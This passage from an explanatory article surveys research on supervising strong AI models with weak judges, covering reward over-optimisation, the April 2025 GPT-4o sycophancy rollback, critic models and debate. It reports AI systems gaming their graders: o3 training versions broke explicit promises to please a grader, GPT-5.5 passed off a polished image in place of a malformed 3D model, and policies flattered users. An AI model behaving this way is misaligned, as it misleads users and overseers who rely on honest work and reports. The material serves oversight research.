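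The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they show that model's preferences and not necessarily which assistant gave better answers. A panel of experts might have ranked the two differently, especially on advice that is fluent but wrong. People were also still involved indirectly, since they chose the three qualities and wrote the task description. Wen and colleagues say that people would still need to check whether a model interprets such principles as intended.

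### People as weak supervisors

Most of these experiments used a small model as the weak supervisor, but the blog-post task used five people. They labelled 48 pairs as examples for the model's prompt and 100 more to measure human accuracy. They were right on 60% of the test pairs but only 53.8% of the examples, where guessing would give 50%. The model reached about 80% with labels it generated itself, but fell well short of that with the human labels in its prompt.

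With so few examples and an accuracy of 53.8%, the human labels contained almost no information about the right answers. The result shows that nearly random labels aren't enough to bring out what a model knows. It doesn't rule out improving a stronger model with better human labels. Labels from an expert who is right 75% of the time on difficult questions would be much more informative.

The chess models trained on weak players' games also had human supervisors, but they had no pretraining, so they show the effect of removing random errors, not of drawing out existing knowledge. The results of Geng and colleagues suggest that a weak supervisor may help more by comparing answers than by writing them, though their experiment used no human labels.

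Burns and colleagues suggested having young schoolchildren provide the weak labels in a future study. GPQA would allow a similar test with adults. Researchers could train copies of a strong model on skilled outsiders' answers, specialists' answers and the official answers, then compare the results. The newest models already answer nearly all the Diamond questions correctly, so they would have little to gain. It would be more useful to test whether training on the outsiders' answers made a model worse, and whether a method that lets the model depart from those answers could prevent this.

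### Does weak supervision suffice?

The optimistic reading is that a developer needs only rough labels and a good training method. Students beat their supervisors in almost all of the original experiments, even with ordinary training. Better methods then recovered most of the gap on language tasks, and the agents' best method recovered nearly all of it on chat and mathematics. An assistant trained on no human labels was competitive with one trained on production-quality labels.

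A sceptic could argue that these tests are in some ways easier than real supervision will be. Researchers know the answers, so they can discard methods that don't work. The supervisors' mistakes are mostly those a small model makes, and a large model seems to have trouble copying them. The large model was probably also trained on a lot of text in which people do the same tasks correctly.

The results on common misconceptions count somewhat against the sceptical view. Many people share these mistakes, so a model labelling its own data could easily have settled on what people believe instead of what is true. It labelled the data well enough to come within about a point of gold labels. However, the questions have been public since 2021, so the model may have seen the answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues couldn't check, because the Llama training data isn't available. They point out that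 the data for the Claude assistant was certainly not part of its pretraining.

The failure at production scale is better evidence for the sceptics, because that test was the closest of the agents' tests to what a developer would do. It was one attempt with one method, but the original experiments also did worst on reward modelling with real ChatGPT data. In both cases the model had to learn what people prefer in a chatbot's answers, which is vaguer than whether a chess move wins. The agents' success on public preference data shows that this vagueness isn't always a barrier, at least for small models.

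Most of these experiments also leave out a difficulty that arises once the student starts producing work of its own. In the original design, the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, and the researchers never used the resulting reward models to train a policy. In RLHF, the policy keeps changing, and the supervisor has to judge work unlike anything it has judged before. The Center for AI Safety saw how this can go wrong when it built an LLM judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge was set to match human verdicts on earlier models, which had succeeded on about 3% of projects. On newer models it was far too generous:

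| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress, but it accepted work that a client would reject. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file. The judge was as capable as before, but the work had become good enough that the judge missed its faults. Training a policy to please such a judge would presumably produce more attractive pictures before it produced better 3D models.

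The evidence supports the view that weak labels can improve a stronger model when the model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels fit the right idea better than similar ones. The experiments don't show that ordinary human labels meet the second condition. Annotators tend to prefer assertive answers and overlook factual errors, so their mistakes on difficult questions may be closer to systematic than random.

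If so, a small number of expert labels could help a lot, provided the developer collects them on the right pairs of answers. In the example with 100 medical pairs, the swayed supervisor's labels suggested that the developer wanted confident answers. An expert could correct this by judging only pairs in which the wrong answer sounds more confident. If the expert has a 90% chance of being right on each pair, independently of the others, the majority of just eleven labels would favour the correct answers more than 99.9% of the time. Training a real model would take more than eleven labels, and they would need enough weight to overcome the swayed supervisor's labels. This only works for questions on which experts can still tell a correct answer from a convincing one. For harder questions, the developer would first have to help the experts judge better.

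## When judges can be misled, and what AI assistance adds

Training a model to win a judge's approval usually raises both approval and quality at first. Once the easy improvements run out, the judge overrates more of the highest-scoring answers. Approval can then keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

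### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's scores and treated the large model's scores for the policy's answers as their true quality.

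The smaller model's score kept climbing, but the true score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the results, one for sampling n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-n), and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. The fitted constant α describes how fast quality first rises, and the fitted constant β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. This β is different from the β used for the penalty in RLHF or for an annotator's sensitivity.

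In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α / 2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, picking the best of 4 answers gives a gain of 0.61. The gain peaks at 0.83 with about 43 answers, then falls to 0.66 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 60,000, even though the smaller model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model had an effect like stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

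If the smaller model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise that varied as much as the true score, half of every gain in score would be real, and quality would never fall. Because quality did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had a different distribution or a different cause. One such cause would be a feature that the reward model consistently overrates.

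The problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on comparisons, when GPT-4 judged quality. It is less clear how far extra labels postpone the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit formula for its effect.

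These experiments treated the large reward model as always right, so the curve shows only the harm from copying a judge imperfectly. Real annotators, however, make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely changing how often the answers were correct.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

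OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly because users' approval had been a poor guide to its quality. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

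The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone would have done.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

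The testers were experienced designers of model behaviour, not doctors or lawyers. Some of them noticed a fault that users were rewarding, although they did not explicitly identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had only a vague impression to weigh against favourable numbers. It has since said that it will add one and will block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following flattering advice, but not when they never find out that the advice was wrong.

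### Models that side with their grader

A policy can over-optimise by repeating whatever has scored well, without representing its judge. But a model may also learn that a grader exists and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this second behaviour reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

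The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by training two copies of the same model on invented documents to change what they believed. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish.

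| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 other coding tests, siding with the grader over users or developers also became more common on average, though the trend varied by test. These versions came from a training run for capabilities and had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

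A high score from an expert grader therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned good medical practice or has learned to produce whatever it predicts a medical grader will reward. The two would lead to different answers only when the grader is mistaken or the model predicts that nobody is checking.

### Are experts harder to mislead?

Experts find more hidden errors than crowd workers, so it should be harder for a model to win experts' approval with wrong answers. However, the comparisons that established experts' advantage at finding errors used fixed sets of outputs. They did not involve training one policy on experts' approval and another on crowd workers' approval, so they don't show where each would begin to go wrong.

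Wen and colleagues used experienced evaluators. Those who judged programs were computer science and electronic engineering students who knew Python and could run the code. But they had only ten minutes for each program, and the study didn't include a less experienced group for comparison. The GPT-4o case allows a comparison between expert testers and users, but it is a single episode, and no one quantified the testers' doubts.

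A simple calculation suggests that experts are misled less often than crowd workers, but can still be misled most of the time if the policy generates enough answers. Suppose one answer in 50 contains an error that crowd workers miss and that makes them prefer that answer to a correct one, while only one in 1,000 misleads experts in this way. If the policy writes 64 answers and keeps the judge's favourite, that answer is misleading 73% of the time with crowd workers and 6% of the time with experts. With 1,000 answers, the experts' figure rises to 63%.

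### Sandwiching

If even experts can be misled, a developer might use AI to help them judge. Testing whether this works is difficult because somebody has to know the right answers. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than non-experts at a task but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, using any help they like from AI but none from experts or their writings. Experts only check the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give sound medical advice, and doctors would review it. The non-experts represent people who may one day have to supervise a model that knows more than they do.

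*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, which is drawn largely from practice exams, many of them on specialised subjects. The rest came from QuALITY and were about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story.

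| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The chatbot, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People assisted by the chatbot scored higher than it did alone and higher than they did unaided, closing 55% to 63% of the gap between unaided people and experts. They did this partly by cross-examining the chatbot, asking about each option separately, restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story. On exam questions, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long arguments.

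The study had only four participants per task, because the researchers removed one person from each group for doing far better than the rest without help. No experts took part. The researchers used the answer key instead, and the "experts" on QuALITY were people who had time to read the story. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which supervisors of a superhuman model could not. This probably mattered little, since participants' accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

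### AI-written criticism

A critic model points out possible faults for a human judge to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. They paid annotators to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The annotators then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and could easily tell which had caught the bug because they had put it there. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic.

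CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human annotators did. The annotators had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think they did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library.

The critic also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Annotators who edited its critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than annotators working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than the critic. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), other annotators preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. But the assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's own. Annotators mainly removed bad comments, and added new ones less often.

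Whether a critic helps can depend on how well the reviewer tells its correct flags from its false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 16 of them along with 24 of the 80 sound ones. A reviewer who accepts every flag is right 72% of the time, which is worse than the 80% they would get by approving every program. If the reviewer instead dismisses three-quarters of the false alarms and a tenth of the correct flags, accuracy rises to about 88%.

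The researchers also ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the difference is due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. There were also no gold labels, so a persuasive false alarm could have counted as a success.

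### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks one. Each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with difficult QuALITY questions. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the system confirmed were genuine. In most sessions the debaters were people, many from New York University's debating team. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions one adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan,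 Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with language models as the debaters.

| Study | Judges | Debaters and advisers | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

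Judges in the first study were wrong 40% of the time when a human adviser argued for the wrong answer, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. That difference may explain why debate brought no benefit with GPT-4. Debate's 10-point advantage with human debaters was only just statistically significant, and the researchers collected the debates and consultancies over partly different periods.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model, acting as the judge, would find most convincing. With a single adviser, this made language-model judges less accurate, as expected from over-optimisation. In debate it made them more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. Selecting arguments to convince the judge can therefore improve accuracy when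 two debaters argue for opposing answers.

In both studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so much of the benefit could come from passing on evidence. A doctor judging medical advice, by contrast, can see the whole answer but may not notice what is wrong with it.

### Tests with newer models

More recent studies have tried debate without a hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) extended this with 507 human judgements and Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The judges were not experts in these topics, and the researchers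 arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). After the debate, judges were still not accurate enough to provide good training labels. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

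Debate helped language model judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when a weak judge will benefit from debate. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the model that wrote the solution. The critic made no real difference in the other two.

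The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings of critic and judge are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before using a critic.

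### When help makes judgement worse

An adviser with no opponent can mislead a judge by leaving things out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of judges' mistakes in consultancies with human advisers, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. A doctor who asks an AI to explain its own recommendation could be misled in the same way, since the explanation may be accurate but omit the patient's kidney disease.

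Help can also raise a judge's confidence more than their accuracy. With the chatbot, Bowman and colleagues' participants went from slightly underconfident to overconfident in their answers to exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of 100 questions, but it was right on 81% of those 84 questions. Some participants had accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to doubt them.

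Bowman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which simple AI explanations made people trust a system too much. Teams in that research did worse when people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem themselves. Asking experts to record a judgement before they see any help is an easy precaution, and it also shows how often the help changes their minds.

Language-model judges can also rely too heavily on help. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, judges became far less likely to check the solution once a critic had commented on it, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. If human annotators relied too heavily on one critic, its mistakes would also become systematic errors in their labels, which pooling can't remove.

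An AI critic may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose a doctor misses 40% of a model's errors. If a critic independently misses 30%, then 12% go undetected by both. But a critic built on the same model may have learned the same falsehoods that caused many of those errors. If it misses 80% of the errors the doctor misses, 32% of all the errors go undetected, and the doctor may take the critic's lack of objections as evidence that the answer is correct.

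The tests of CriticGPT could not measure this risk well. The critic and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, and people had either inserted or already caught the bugs used in the tests, so the tests contained no errors that both people and the critic overlook. A critic from another developer might help, but not necessarily much, since the nine models in Kohli's panel came from seven families and were still worth only about two independent votes.

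### Does assistance improve the trained model?

Most of these studies measured only whether people or models judged better with help. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train one policy on critic-assisted labels and another on unassisted labels, then compare the code they write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also noted that it might not, because critics can introduce consistent biases of their own. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to use such critics in its labelling work, but did not report the effect on the resulting models.

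Direct evidence comes from an experiment with a language-model judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without access to the correct answers and was not updated during training. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected a solution.

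| What rewarded the model | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The PGR defined earlier starts instead from the weak supervisor's own performance, and the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. By that measure, training with the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%.

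The critic made a bigger difference later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability makes the critic more useful than the two extra points suggest.

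Getting this result took careful adjustment. When critiques had no word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. A critic that didn't learn alongside the policy worked no better than the judge alone. The policy was able to exploit the judge sooner when the judge was asked for a preference between two solutions than when it was asked about one at a time. The critic was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the truth, even when the researchers used the correct answers to reward it for doing so.

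Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where each problem has one correct final answer. They warn that in fields without such answers, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Their judge was also similar in design and training data to the model it judged, so a human expert might make different mistakes and benefit from different help.
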